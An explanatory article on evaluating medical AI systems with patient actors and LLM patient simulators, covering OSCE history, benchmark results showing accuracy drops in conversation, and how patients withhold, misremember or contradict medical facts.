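# Testing medical AI with simulated patients who give unreliable histories and have several conditions

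## How medical AI is examined with simulated patients

A simulated patient is a person or program that plays a patient from a written case. Medical schools have used simulated patients to teach and examine students since the 1960s, and researchers now use them to examine AI systems that talk with patients. A patient actor is a trained person who works from a script (medical schools say "standardised patient"). A patient simulator is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to answer as the patient would. Some simulated patients are designed to be difficult because they withhold facts, misremember, contradict themselves, or have several diseases whose treatments conflict.

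### The parts of a consultation

A consultation starts with the history, which is what the patient tells the clinician about symptoms, past illness, medicines and life. In an invented case, a 58-year-old man sees a primary care doctor because his chest feels tight. By asking questions, the doctor learns that for about four months the tightness has come on when he climbs stairs, that it goes away within five minutes of sitting down, and that he smokes. Getting facts from a patient by asking is called elicitation. It matters here because the same complaint could come from the heart, the esophagus, the lungs, a strained muscle or a panic attack. The doctor keeps a ranked list of these possibilities, called the differential diagnosis, and adjusts it after each answer. Tightness that comes with effort and goes away with rest puts angina, in which narrowed arteries supply too little blood to the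 heart muscle, at the top of the list. Burning after meals would have suggested acid reflux.

The physical examination and tests come next. For this man, the tests would include an ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), blood tests and perhaps a scan of the arteries. The treatment plan might consist of a nitrate spray for attacks, a daily medicine to make them less frequent, a statin, aspirin and help with giving up smoking. Follow-up means seeing him again in a few weeks to check whether the attacks have eased, and telling him to call an ambulance if the pain ever comes on at rest and doesn't go away.

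Management reasoning means deciding on tests, treatment and follow-up, and it is a separate skill from diagnosis. A doctor can correctly diagnose angina and still prescribe a drug that harms the patient, for instance because the doctor doesn't know what other medicines the patient takes.

### Where patient actors and the OSCE came from

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first patient actor at the University of Southern California in 1963. According to Penn Medicine's *Acting Sick*, a healthy artist's model named Rose McWilliams played "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, for students to examine. Barrows had coached her to show the signs of a real patient at the county hospital, including a blind eye and anxiety, and gave her a checklist for recording what each student did.

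The idea of the standardized patient came partly from a patient who deliberately misled a doctor. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows was looking after the patients for a neurology board examination when one of them complained that a candidate had been hostile and rough. The patient said he had "fixed" the candidate by moving an abnormal foot reflex from one side to the other. Barrows concluded that a person could produce neurological signs at will. Several other medical schools complained to the dean about the use of actors.

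A simulated patient used for teaching only needs to be lifelike, but one used in an examination must also be the same for every candidate. The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014) traces the word "standardised" to this use in testing. In older clinical examinations, a student saw one real patient at length (the "long case") and a few more briefly, and could get an easy patient or a hard one. Fergus Gleeson, who helped design the replacement, calls this the "luck of the draw" in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026).

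The replacement was the OSCE, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination. Candidates rotate through timed stations. At each one they all face the same task, such as taking a history from a patient actor or explaining a diagnosis, and an examiner marks them against fixed criteria. Ronald Harden and colleagues published a forerunner in Glasgow in 1975. Gleeson dates the first full OSCE to June 1977, in the surgery finals at Dundee, where over 100 students went through 20 stations in a morning. The name appeared in print in 1979. Some examiners resented the loss of freedom, and one described the checklists to Gleeson as "intellectual boredom". The format also requires a lot of staff and planning, but it still spread around the world. The United States added a clinical skills examination of 12 patient encounters to its medical licensing in 2004, but dropped it permanently after the pandemic.

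### Checklists and overall ratings

Examiners mark a station in two main ways, often together. With a checklist, they tick off specific actions, such as asking what brings the pain on, whether the patient smokes and what medicines the patient takes. With an overall rating (called a "global rating" in the literature), they judge the candidate's whole performance, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. A candidate who asks questions in no sensible order can still earn ticks on the checklist. An examiner giving an overall rating would probably mark that candidate down, but it is harder to predict by how much.

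Medical educators long held that checklists don't capture growing expertise. Wood and Pugh traced this belief mainly to one study with two psychiatry stations, and tested it with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Across 27 stations, they found only one where global ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, pooled the studies that used both methods and found a correlation of 0.76 between them. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either method. Ratings were more consistent from station to station (reliability 0.80, against 0.69 for checklists), and one rating scale can serve many cases, whereas every case needs its own checklist.

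A correlation of 0.76 means that the two scores share a little under 60% of their variation, so they can still disagree, and they may do so on history-taking. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two methods for 93 students at a Saudi medical college. The scores shared less than half of their variation at three of the five history stations, but more than half at all three management stations. This is only a hint, because another history station showed some of the closest agreement in the examination, and Khan and Khan suspect that differences between examiners and between patient actors played a part. Still, when an AI system is scored on history-taking, it helps to know which kind of score was used.

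### One case in three forms

The oldest way to examine a medical AI system is a written vignette with a question. The man with the tight chest would look like this:

> For four months, a 58-year-old man who smokes has had tightness across his chest when he climbs stairs. It stops within five minutes of rest. It is unrelated to meals, and pressing on the chest does not reproduce it. His resting ECG is normal. What is the most likely diagnosis?

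Someone else has already done most of the consultation for whoever answers this vignette. They have asked the questions, left out the answers that led nowhere, put the patient's words into clinical terms and ordered the ECG. The remark about meals makes reflux unlikely, and the one about pressing on the chest makes muscle strain unlikely. The candidate also doesn't have to decide when to stop asking questions, as a doctor in a clinic does. If the question is multiple-choice, the right answer is among the options. Vignettes are cheap, identical for every candidate and a fair test of medical knowledge, but they don't test the ability to elicit a history.

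With a patient actor, the same facts go into a script that the candidate never sees:

> You are 58 and drive a delivery van. Begin by saying that your chest has felt "a bit tight". If asked when it happens, say that it happens on the stairs and has done for about four months. If asked what stops it, say that it stops when you sit down for a few minutes. If asked about smoking, say that you have smoked a pack a day since you were twenty. Your father died of a heart attack at 61. Mention this only if asked about your family.

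The AI system now starts out knowing only that the patient's chest feels tight. It has to ask whether climbing stairs brings on the tightness, whether rest relieves it, and whether the patient smokes. It also has to choose the tests and decide when it has enough information. No script covers every question, so the actor playing the patient has to improvise, and Penn Medicine looks for actors who do this well.

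The best-known tests with simulated patients involve AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AMIE with patient actors over several visits. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) reports on its use in a real primary care clinic.

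An earlier AMIE study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, set the pattern for turning an OSCE into a test of AI. Twenty patient actors consulted AMIE and 20 primary care doctors by text chat, using 159 scenarios, which are the full written cases behind the simulated patients. In each scenario, the same actor had one conversation with AMIE and one with a doctor. Three independent physicians then rated every conversation, and the researchers used the median score. The raters used a long set of scales, many of them adapted from a practical examination of the Royal College of Physicians in Britain and from a questionnaire that British doctors use to collect patient feedback. The actors also gave ratings. The researchers did not tell the raters which conversations were AMIE's, but they doubted how well this blinding worked because AMIE's style differed from the doctors'.

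Because the consultations took place by text chat, neither AMIE nor the doctors could listen to a chest or see a patient wince. In a later version of the examination, described in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors uploaded skin photographs, laboratory results and ECG traces into the chat. Palepu (2026) described simulated consultations by live video in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.

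Actors can make the AI system's task easier than real patients would. The AMIE researchers acknowledged that their actors may have described symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients do, and may have understood more of the medical context. Actors are also not in pain or afraid. If the script has the actor send an ECG without being asked, the AI system doesn't have to recognize that one is needed.

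In the third form, a patient simulator plays the man. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this form in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* to build MedSP1000, a benchmark based on 1,638 teaching cases written for human patient actors. They split each case into four packets. The AI under test, which plays the doctor, gets only the setting and the opening complaint. A second model gets the patient's script. A third, the environment controller, holds the examination findings and test results and releases them on request. A fourth marks the transcript against a checklist. In our man's case, the controller would hold his ECG and release it only if the AI requested it.

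A stroke example shows why information is split between the patient simulator and the controller. The patient simulator mentions slurred speech, a weak right arm and warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The controller holds the brain scan and the result of a clotting test. Before giving a clot-dissolving drug, the AI has to recognize that warfarin makes the clotting test necessary and ask the controller for the result.

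Of the seven models that Liang and colleagues tested, the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 60.4% of the checklist items, and the best model built for medicine completed 40.0%. They also found that good results on fixed questions did not reliably carry over to the simulated consultations. The checklists come from teaching materials and include items on professionalism and on recognising one's own errors, where every model did badly. The scores therefore don't measure harm to patients, but they do show that a model can know a great deal of medicine and still leave out much of what a teacher expects in a consultation.

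Simulators make it easier to test an AI system on many cases. Running 1,638 cases with actors would be a very large undertaking, because actors need recruiting, training, scheduling and paying. But simulated patients tend to be too forthcoming. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play both patient and doctor in four children's cases and asked clinicians and patient volunteers to judge the result. In one case, a simulated teenager who had harmed herself told the whole story as soon as she was asked what had happened, with none of the hesitation that the judges knew from real patients. Clinicians also found the simulated patients too easy to persuade. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the size of the problem may have changed. Overly forthcoming patients matter for any test of how well an AI system draws out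 a history, because a system that gets the full story after one question has shown very little skill in asking.

### Stress tests

A stress test here is a case made harder in a known way to find where the AI's performance fails, not the treadmill test that cardiologists call by the same name. The test's authors start from a base scenario, such as the man with angina described so far, and write a hard scenario on the same condition with a difficulty added. Suppose he also takes sildenafil for erectile dysfunction but is embarrassed and will mention it only if the doctor asks directly about such medicines. The diagnosis is still angina, but sildenafil together with a nitrate spray can make blood pressure fall dangerously, so a plan that was right in the base scenario is now unsafe. In another version, he freely tells the doctor that he had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year. The difficulty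 then is weighing aspirin's protection for his heart against some risk to his stomach.

When a base scenario and a hard scenario cover the same condition, the test designers know what they changed. If an AI system passes the base scenario and fails the hard one, the added difficulty is the likely cause. Using a rare disease would also make the case harder, but a failure would then be difficult to interpret. Even with the same condition, one pair of scenarios proves little, because the same system may do better or worse on the same case from one day to the next.

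A written vignette can include a second condition, such as an ulcer, or two statements that contradict each other. It cannot test whether the AI would uncover a fact the patient is withholding, such as sildenafil use. If the vignette mentions the drug, the AI already has the fact, and if it doesn't, the AI has no way to find it. Testing this requires a conversation with a human or simulated patient who follows the script and doesn't volunteer the fact.

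The scoring criteria have to change when the case changes. The base scenario's checklist has no item for sildenafil, and the physicians who rate the conversation see only what the man and the AI said. Unless the hard scenario's criteria include the drug, a polite and orderly consultation that ends with a nitrate prescription could score as well as it did in the base scenario.

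## Why cooperative patients with one disease make too easy a test

Many patients withhold or misremember facts, and many have more than one disease. Most tests of medical AI leave out both difficulties, and a system that does well on simple cases may do much worse on cases that include them. This is the argument for using hard scenarios, even though they take more work to write and score than base scenarios. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

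### Patients withhold facts and misremember them

*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys of American adults, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and the other of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. Participants said whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" each of seven things. In the younger sample, 81.1% had withheld at least one, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

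| What people had avoided telling a clinician | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| That they disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| That they did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| That they had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| That they had not taken a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| That they did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
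| That they took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| That they had taken someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The first two rows account for much of the totals. A patient who hides disagreement may go home and ignore the advice, but the doctor still had the facts needed to choose a treatment. The man with angina who keeps quiet about sildenafil belongs in the row for unmentioned medicines, where the figures are much lower.

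People in the younger sample gave embarrassment as a reason for 60.9% of the things they had withheld, and people in the older sample did so for 49.9%. Even more of them wanted to avoid being judged or lectured. About a third of the time, they hadn't thought the fact mattered, and a direct question might well have brought it out. People in worse health were slightly more likely to have withheld something.

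These percentages count anyone who has "ever" withheld something at an appointment, so none of them is the chance that a patient withholds something at a given visit. In *Lying to your doctor*, O'Connor and Frias (2025) asked 307 American adults about a shorter period, the past year. Over half of both the younger and the older participants had lied to their doctor about exercise and about diet, but the study did not cover medicines or past illnesses, which matter more for a prescription. A narrower question also gives a much lower rate. In US national survey data from 2011 to 2018, 10.8% of 7,738 women had withheld information because they worried about the privacy or security of their records (*Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns*).

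Other patients get facts wrong without meaning to hide anything. *Managing Blood Pressure Beyond Viral Suppression for Patient and Provider Perspectives* quotes a 59-year-old man with HIV whose doctor had added a second blood pressure medicine. He thought it replaced the first, so he took only one, and his blood pressure ran high until the doctor asked about it. *The reliability of medical illness reporting in a randomized clinical trial* cites a study in an inner-city emergency department, where 71 of 114 patients (62%) reported their major illnesses accurately, judging by their records. In *(Dis)concordance of comorbidity data and cancer status*, all 121 patients had cancer on their charts, but only 31 reported it on a questionnaire. Some of the others may have thought the questionnaire was about their other illnesses. The patients' answers on diabetes and high blood pressure agreed well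 with the charts.

How much misreporting researchers find depends on how they check. *Rethinking Resistant Hypertension* covers patients whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment. Researchers who relied on indirect evidence, such as patients' own reports and prescription refills, found that 13 to 19% were not taking their medicines properly. Researchers who watched patients swallow the pills, or tested their blood and urine, found 45 to 49%.

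Those are patients whose treatment seems to be failing, and other groups look better. *Measuring adherence to antihypertensive medication using an objective test in older adults* used urine tests in ordinary primary care and found that fewer than 5% of patients were not taking their blood pressure medicines, although a third could not give a sample. In *Inflammatory bowel disease patients provide reliable self‐reported medical information*, all 182 patients correctly gave the generic name of their main drug, but only 74.2% of their answers about combinations of drugs matched the records. Unreliable histories are common enough to belong in a test, but these figures don't give test designers a single realistic rate to use.

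### Many patients have more than one condition

Multimorbidity is easier to count because researchers can search medical records. MacRae, McMinn and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of varying the number and selection of conditions*, looked for 80 long-term conditions in the records of 1.17 million people registered with English general practices. They found at least two in 20.4% of people in their twenties, 51.5% in their fifties, 69.9% in their sixties, 84.4% in their seventies and 93.4% of those aged 80 or over. *Temporal multimorbidity patterns and cluster identification* reports a similar rise in records from British Columbia, from about 10% of adults under 45 to about 75% of those aged 70 or over.

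Multimorbidity also affects younger people. *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding* covers 7.3 million English adults with multimorbidity, more than a third of whom were under 50 when it first appeared in their records. Still, older people see doctors more often. In O'Connor and Frias's survey, 43% of the older adults saw a doctor three to nine times a year, compared with 20% of the younger ones. Multimorbidity is therefore probably more common among patients in a waiting room than in the population.

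All these percentages depend on what counts as a condition. When MacRae and colleagues counted only the two most common conditions, 4.6% of the whole population had multimorbidity. The figure rose to 29.5% with the ten most common and 40.5% with all 80. Nine lists published by other researchers gave figures from 11.1% to 36.4%. *Effect of timeframes to define long term conditions and sociodemographic factors* used a broad definition, counting any of 212 conditions recorded even once in a person's history. By that definition, at least 70% of adults had multimorbidity in every group from the richest areas to the poorest.

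Many pairs of conditions also cause no trouble together. The 80 conditions include psoriasis and hearing loss, and a person with both counts as multimorbid although neither affects the other's treatment. They also include coronary heart disease and erectile dysfunction, and a nitrate spray for the first is dangerous for a man who takes sildenafil for the second. Prevalence figures count both people alike, so they don't show how often treatments conflict, though they are still a good reason to test AI systems on patients with several diseases.

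### Most tests leave both out

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical medical benchmark as a single question with one correct diagnosis and all the evidence supplied at the start. Tests with simulated patients add a conversation, but the patients tend to be easy. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier patient simulators for being overly cooperative or giving away key information too early, like the simulated teenager who told her whole story after one question. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of patient simulators and found that few covered multimorbidity. Those simulators were for teaching students, so the review is only indirect evidence about tests of AI.

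None of these sources counts how many AI tests include difficult patients. Kesmen's and Fajardo's groups also had some interest in making the gap they describe look wide, because each was presenting a new benchmark to fill it. Their work has started to close that gap. Fajardo's simulated patients have a changing emotional state and decide at each turn what to say and what to withhold, while Kesmen's have up to four conditions at once. The claim was probably true of almost all tests until recently, but it is becoming less true.

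### Good scores on tidy cases do not carry over

AI models now score close to the maximum on medical exam questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 95.84% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. This score doesn't show how much of that ability remains when the model has to talk to a patient.

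The best-known early experiment is CRAFT-MD, reported in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that are now several generations old. Each of 2,000 written cases, most of them from MedQA, was given to a patient simulator, and the model under test had to question the simulator and then make a diagnosis. With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 was right in 82.0% of cases when it read the written case and 62.7% when it questioned the simulated patient. Without the answer choices, its accuracy was 48.6% with the written case and 26.4% in conversation. The other three models also did worse in conversation. Johri said in Harvard Medical School's account of the study that exam questions often contain "medical terminology or buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process".

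Two further versions of the multiple-choice test help explain why GPT-4 scored lower in conversation than on the original vignette. With only the patient's opening description, it scored 52.0%, so its follow-up questions had raised its score by about 11 points. When Johri and colleagues rewrote everything the patient had said as a single paragraph, GPT-4 scored 66.9%, so having the facts scattered through a conversation had lowered its score by about 4 points. The remaining 15-point gap between the rewritten conversation and the original vignette presumably comes mostly from facts that GPT-4 never obtained.

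When Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) turned MedQA problems into step-by-step consultations in *AgentClinic*, accuracy also fell, sometimes to below a tenth of its original level. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* describes an independent repeat of CRAFT-MD with neurosurgery board questions, in which accuracy fell again.

The patients in CRAFT-MD were cooperative, and each case had one correct diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that scores fall when a conversation replaces a vignette, but it does not show that they fall further when the patient is difficult, and the case for hard scenarios depends on that further drop.

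Kesmen and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on patients with several conditions. They gave models a list of possible conditions and asked for all the ones that a patient had. In one of their two sets of cases, GPT-5.6 read the full record and named exactly the right conditions for 30% of patients with one condition, 10% with two, 4% with three and none with four. When it had to question the patient, the figures were 27%, 6%, 0% and 0%. The records contained enough information for a simple statistical model to recover the full set of conditions for at least 79% of patients. The scoring is strict, since one wrong extra diagnosis counts as a failure and each added condition is another chance for error. The cases are also synthetic, and Kesmen and colleagues use "multimorbidity" for any conditions present together, long-term or not. They tested diagnosis, so their results don't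 cover conflicts between treatments.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to distrust high scores: some right answers come from the format of the question. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with a medical image. When they removed the image from 175 questions that clinicians had agreed required it, GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they also shuffled the answer options, its score fell to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, in some cases because the published questions were in their training data.

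This experiment involved no patients, so its results don't predict how the same models would treat a patient who withholds something. The new images may also have been harder to read than the old ones, and shuffling the options didn't hurt performance when the original image was kept. Newer models did modestly better than older ones even under these conditions. The results are a reason to check high scores by changing the questions, and hard scenarios are one way to do that.

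### Doctors are misled too

A patient who hides a medicine can also fool a doctor. The patient who gave Barrows the idea for the patient actor had just misled a human candidate. Without doctors' scores on the same cases, we can't tell whether an AI system's low score reflects a weakness in the system or only a very hard case.

On HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of written medical answers, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and answers written by physicians scored 43.7%, according to the OpenAI figures reproduced in *MDIA* (2026). Without the physicians' score for comparison, 48.1% would sound poor. The first version of the early AMIE study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), reports that specialist physicians rated AMIE above the primary care doctors on 28 of 32 scales. The doctors were not used to text chat, so the comparison may have been unfair to them.

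It also matters which doctors a system is compared with. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on blood cancer cases and concluded that the models' typical errors, such as stopping at the first plausible explanation, are those of novice doctors. A system could match a trainee on such cases and still do much worse than a specialist.

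There is still reason to test, even though the objection is right about what a low score means. If the AI prescribes a nitrate to the man who takes sildenafil, he is in danger whether or not a doctor would have made the same mistake. The doctors' results show whether the mistake was avoidable. If most of them asked about sildenafil, the AI should have asked too.

### Hard cases are not a sample of real patients

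Test designers deliberately choose hard cases. Braitsch and colleagues built their 20 cases to be among the most demanding in the specialty. Kesmen and colleagues used equal numbers of patients with one, two, three and four conditions, a mix no clinic would see. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, took 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tends to publish complex or uncommon ones. A system's failure rate on such cases may not match its failure rate with real patients.

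Suppose that a system produces a safe plan in 95% of base scenarios and 60% of hard ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, its overall score is 77.5%. In a clinic where one patient in ten is as difficult as the hard scenarios, the same system would produce a safe plan for 91.5% of patients. Converting a real system's scores this way requires knowing how often patients present each difficulty at a visit, and the surveys of non-disclosure don't provide that. For now it is safer to report the base and hard scores separately than to average them. Even without those frequencies, the gap between the scores shows which patients the system is likely to fail.

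### Newer models

GPT-4 was the strongest model in CRAFT-MD, and much better models have appeared since. If these models do as well in conversations as on vignettes, part of the argument for testing with difficult patients is out of date. Several groups repeated the comparison in 2026, and the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) still reports that performance often declines when models have to elicit information.

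Ravenda and colleagues published the most direct repeat in November 2026. Each of seven models diagnosed the same 1,000 cases twice, once from the complete record and once by questioning a patient simulator and requesting tests. All seven did worse with the simulator, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the largest drop, from a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 83.9% of cases with the full record to 47.4% when it had to gather the facts itself. It kept 56% of its accuracy, while GPT-4 had kept 54% in the version of CRAFT-MD without answer choices. The cases and tasks differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence, but these results show no sign of the gap closing.

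Part of the drop comes from poor questioning. When GPT-6 Luna received the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer of the seven, its accuracy rose to 56.3%. Another part may arise because the full record includes tests that even a good doctor might not have thought to order, and their results can give the diagnosis away. Ravenda and colleagues tested no doctors for comparison. They also tested none of the larger reasoning models, so the strongest systems might do better.

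Two other 2026 tests show progress. Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models, and newer ones scored higher, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 68.1%. *KlinikeBench* (2026) covers 31 models and 333 tasks. The older GPT-4o got 66.4% of the diagnoses right, and Claude Opus 5 got 90.7%. But to pass a task, a model must also meet other requirements, such as asking essential questions and using the right tools. GPT-4o passed 3.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4%. The larger GPT-6 Astra got 87.4% of the diagnoses right and passed 24.3% of the tasks. Diagnosis has improved a great deal, and the rest of the consultation has also improved, though from a very low level.

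The simulated patients in Hx2Dx volunteer no information, but they answer each question from a script based on a real patient's case. A model that asks the right question gets a true answer, whereas a patient who is embarrassed about a medicine might not tell the truth.

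## Withheld, mistaken and contradictory histories

The doctor's best response to an unreliable history depends on why it is unreliable. If a man with angina hasn't mentioned that his father died of a heart attack only because nobody asked, one question will bring it out. If he is hiding that he takes sildenafil, he may lie when asked, and the doctor will need a pharmacy record or a treatment that is safe whether or not he takes the drug. A test that labels both cases only as "difficult" can't show whether an AI system failed to ask a question or failed to check the answer.

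### What the patient knows and intends

The table sorts seven problems by what the patient knows and means to do. All the examples are variations on the man with angina.

| Problem | What he knows and intends | Example | What may recover the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not volunteered | Knows the fact and would share it, but nobody asks | His father's fatal heart attack | A direct question |
| Vague | Knows more than he has put into words | "My chest feels funny now and then" | Questions about place, timing and triggers |
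| Forgotten | Once knew the fact but can't recall it | A bleeding ulcer 15 years ago | A prompt, an old record or a relative |
| Sincerely wrong | Believes something false | Says the tightness began last month, when it began four months ago | A question put another way, a record or a relative |
| False self-diagnosis | Draws a wrong conclusion from what he has felt | "It's just my acid reflux" | Asking what he felt, then tests |
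| Concealed | Knows the fact and decides to keep quiet | Leaves sildenafil off when he lists his medicines | A direct question without judgement, or a pharmacy record |
| Lied about | Knows the fact and denies it | Says he has never taken sildenafil | Asking again, a record or a test |

A patient withholds a fact when he knows it but doesn't give it, whether he conceals it or merely doesn't volunteer it. He misreports a fact when he gives a false answer, whether he is lying or sincerely mistaken. Forgetting can lead to either a gap or a false report. A doctor who hears "I can't remember" knows that something is missing, but a confident, mistaken "no" sounds the same as a true one.

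*Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, a supplement to the AMIE trial, gives an example of a fact that a patient did not volunteer. The patient is a 53-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and her script lists things to share only if the doctor explicitly asks. One is that she has smoked about ten cigarettes a day for 30 years, which matters because smoking is a risk factor for the disease. She had no reason to hide this, but neither AMIE nor the human doctor asked about smoking at the first visit, so neither learned of it.

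A vague patient answers questions but leaves out the details that would separate one disease from another. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) list five details that tend to be missing: where the symptom is, what it feels like, how long it lasts, how it began, and what makes it better or worse. After interviewing physicians, they also allowed for talkative patients, whose long answers hide the fact that these details are missing.

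A patient who misdiagnoses himself may still describe his symptoms accurately. The danger is that he reports his diagnosis instead of his symptoms. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, define self-diagnosis as proposing a specific diagnosis or treatment based mainly on one's own judgement or on information found online. A self-diagnosis in this sense can be correct, for example when a patient suspects meningitis after a web search. They distinguish it from false beliefs about medicine in general, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. A mother who believes this and says her children are unvaccinated is giving an accurate history.

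The line between concealing and lying is harder to draw. Suppose the man buys his sildenafil without a prescription and tells the doctor, "I'm not on any prescription medicines." The sentence is true, so he is concealing rather than lying, even if he chose the words to mislead. If the doctor then asks whether he buys any medicines himself, he has to tell the truth or lie.

### Incomplete, inconsistent, and false but consistent

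The doctor can't see what the patient knows or intends, and has only the patient's answers, perhaps with a record and some test results. These can be faulty in three ways.

An incomplete history lacks a relevant fact, though everything in it may be true. Doctors know what a history should cover, so they can often spot a gap, such as no mention of the patient's medicines.

In an inconsistent history, two pieces of information conflict, sometimes within a single visit. In one example from Li and colleagues, a doctor asks a parent about new foods for a baby. The parent mentions adding a little millet porridge, then says they haven't added any complementary foods, perhaps because they don't think porridge counts. In another, a patient thinks their blood sugar is under control but gives a reading of 800, which would be an emergency in American units. Either the reading or the patient's belief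 is wrong, and the doctor has to find out which. Li and colleagues stress that these patients are not trying to trick anyone.

A patient's history may conflict with a record or a test, and the patient isn't always the one who is wrong. *Challenges of self-reported medical conditions and electronic medical records* cites a study that measured agreement between elderly patients and their records using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was good for diabetes (0.84) and high blood pressure (0.70), weaker for chronic lung disease (0.55) and poor for chronic low back pain (0.36). Back pain, unlike diabetes, has no clear diagnostic test, so a mismatch may mean only that the patient and the doctor use the term differently.

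Test results can also appear to contradict a true statement. In *Identification of unhealthy alcohol use by self-report and phosphatidylethanol (PEth) blood concentrations*, almost one in five psychiatric inpatients who reported drinking nothing in the past week tested positive for PEth, a substance that forms in the blood only when alcohol is present. But PEth stays detectable for two to four weeks (Rady and Cotter, 2025, *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease*), so a patient who last drank ten days earlier could have told the truth and still tested positive.

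A patient's accounts at different visits contradict each other only if the facts could not have changed in between. The woman with rheumatoid arthritis rates her pain at 6 out of 10 at the first visit, 8 at the second and 6 at the third, because her disease gets worse and then responds to treatment. If she had said at one visit that she had smoked for 30 years and at the next that she had never smoked, at least one statement would be false.

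The third possibility is a history in which all the answers fit together but at least one is false. A doctor cannot detect this from the conversation alone. If a man who takes sildenafil answers every question exactly as a man who doesn't would, the two transcripts are identical, and the doctor can only go by how common such lies are. More questions might lead the patient to contradict himself. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from outside the conversation.

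The AMIE researchers Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) use "information inconsistency" more broadly in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, giving the example of a patient "not sharing all information truthfully". That description also fits patients who lie consistently or merely leave something out, even if nothing they say conflicts. A score on scenarios with this label may therefore combine cases where an AI system could have detected the problem by talking to the patient and cases where it could not.

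### Why patients do it

Besides embarrassment and fear of being judged, people surveyed by Levy and colleagues often gave reasons that had more to do with the doctor than with the information they withheld. In the younger sample, participants said that not wanting to seem a difficult patient was a reason for 50.8% of the things they had withheld, and that not wanting to take up more of the clinician's time was a reason for 45.2%. Participants chose from a list, and Levy and colleagues warn that some may have been explaining their silence in hindsight.

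*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) separately reports the same surveys' answers about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Embarrassment was the most common reason for withholding this information, at over 70% in both samples. More than half the time, people also wanted to keep the information out of their medical record, compared with about a third of the time for everyday matters like diet and medicines. Many feared what would follow, such as having to see a therapist or take antidepressants. A kind manner may not be enough to get these patients to disclose, because they fear the consequences of telling as well as the doctor's reaction.

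Patients may hide the truth because they fear the consequences. Rady and Cotter write that people who drink may worry about their medical care, their job or their relationships. They cite a study of 213 Americans who had received a liver transplant, in which 29% of those with a positive PEth test denied drinking. The study doesn't show why, though transplant patients have obvious reasons to deny it. Someone who skips a medicine because they can't afford it could also be ashamed to say so. None of the main reasons that Levy and colleagues report is about money, so their surveys can't show how often this happens.

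*Phosphatidylethanol as an outcome measure in treatment aimed at controlled drinking* notes that some patients may exaggerate their drinking, rather than understate it, to stress how much they need treatment. A doctor who routinely doubled every patient's figure would overestimate how much these patients drink.

Patients can give a wrong history without meaning to, because they remember poorly. Rady and Cotter say that recall of drinking is especially unreliable in people who drink irregularly or in binges, since they have no usual amount to report. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that patients recalled only 17.4% of the strokes that showed on brain scans. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because some strokes cause no symptoms that a patient would notice, and patients can't report those however well the doctor asks.

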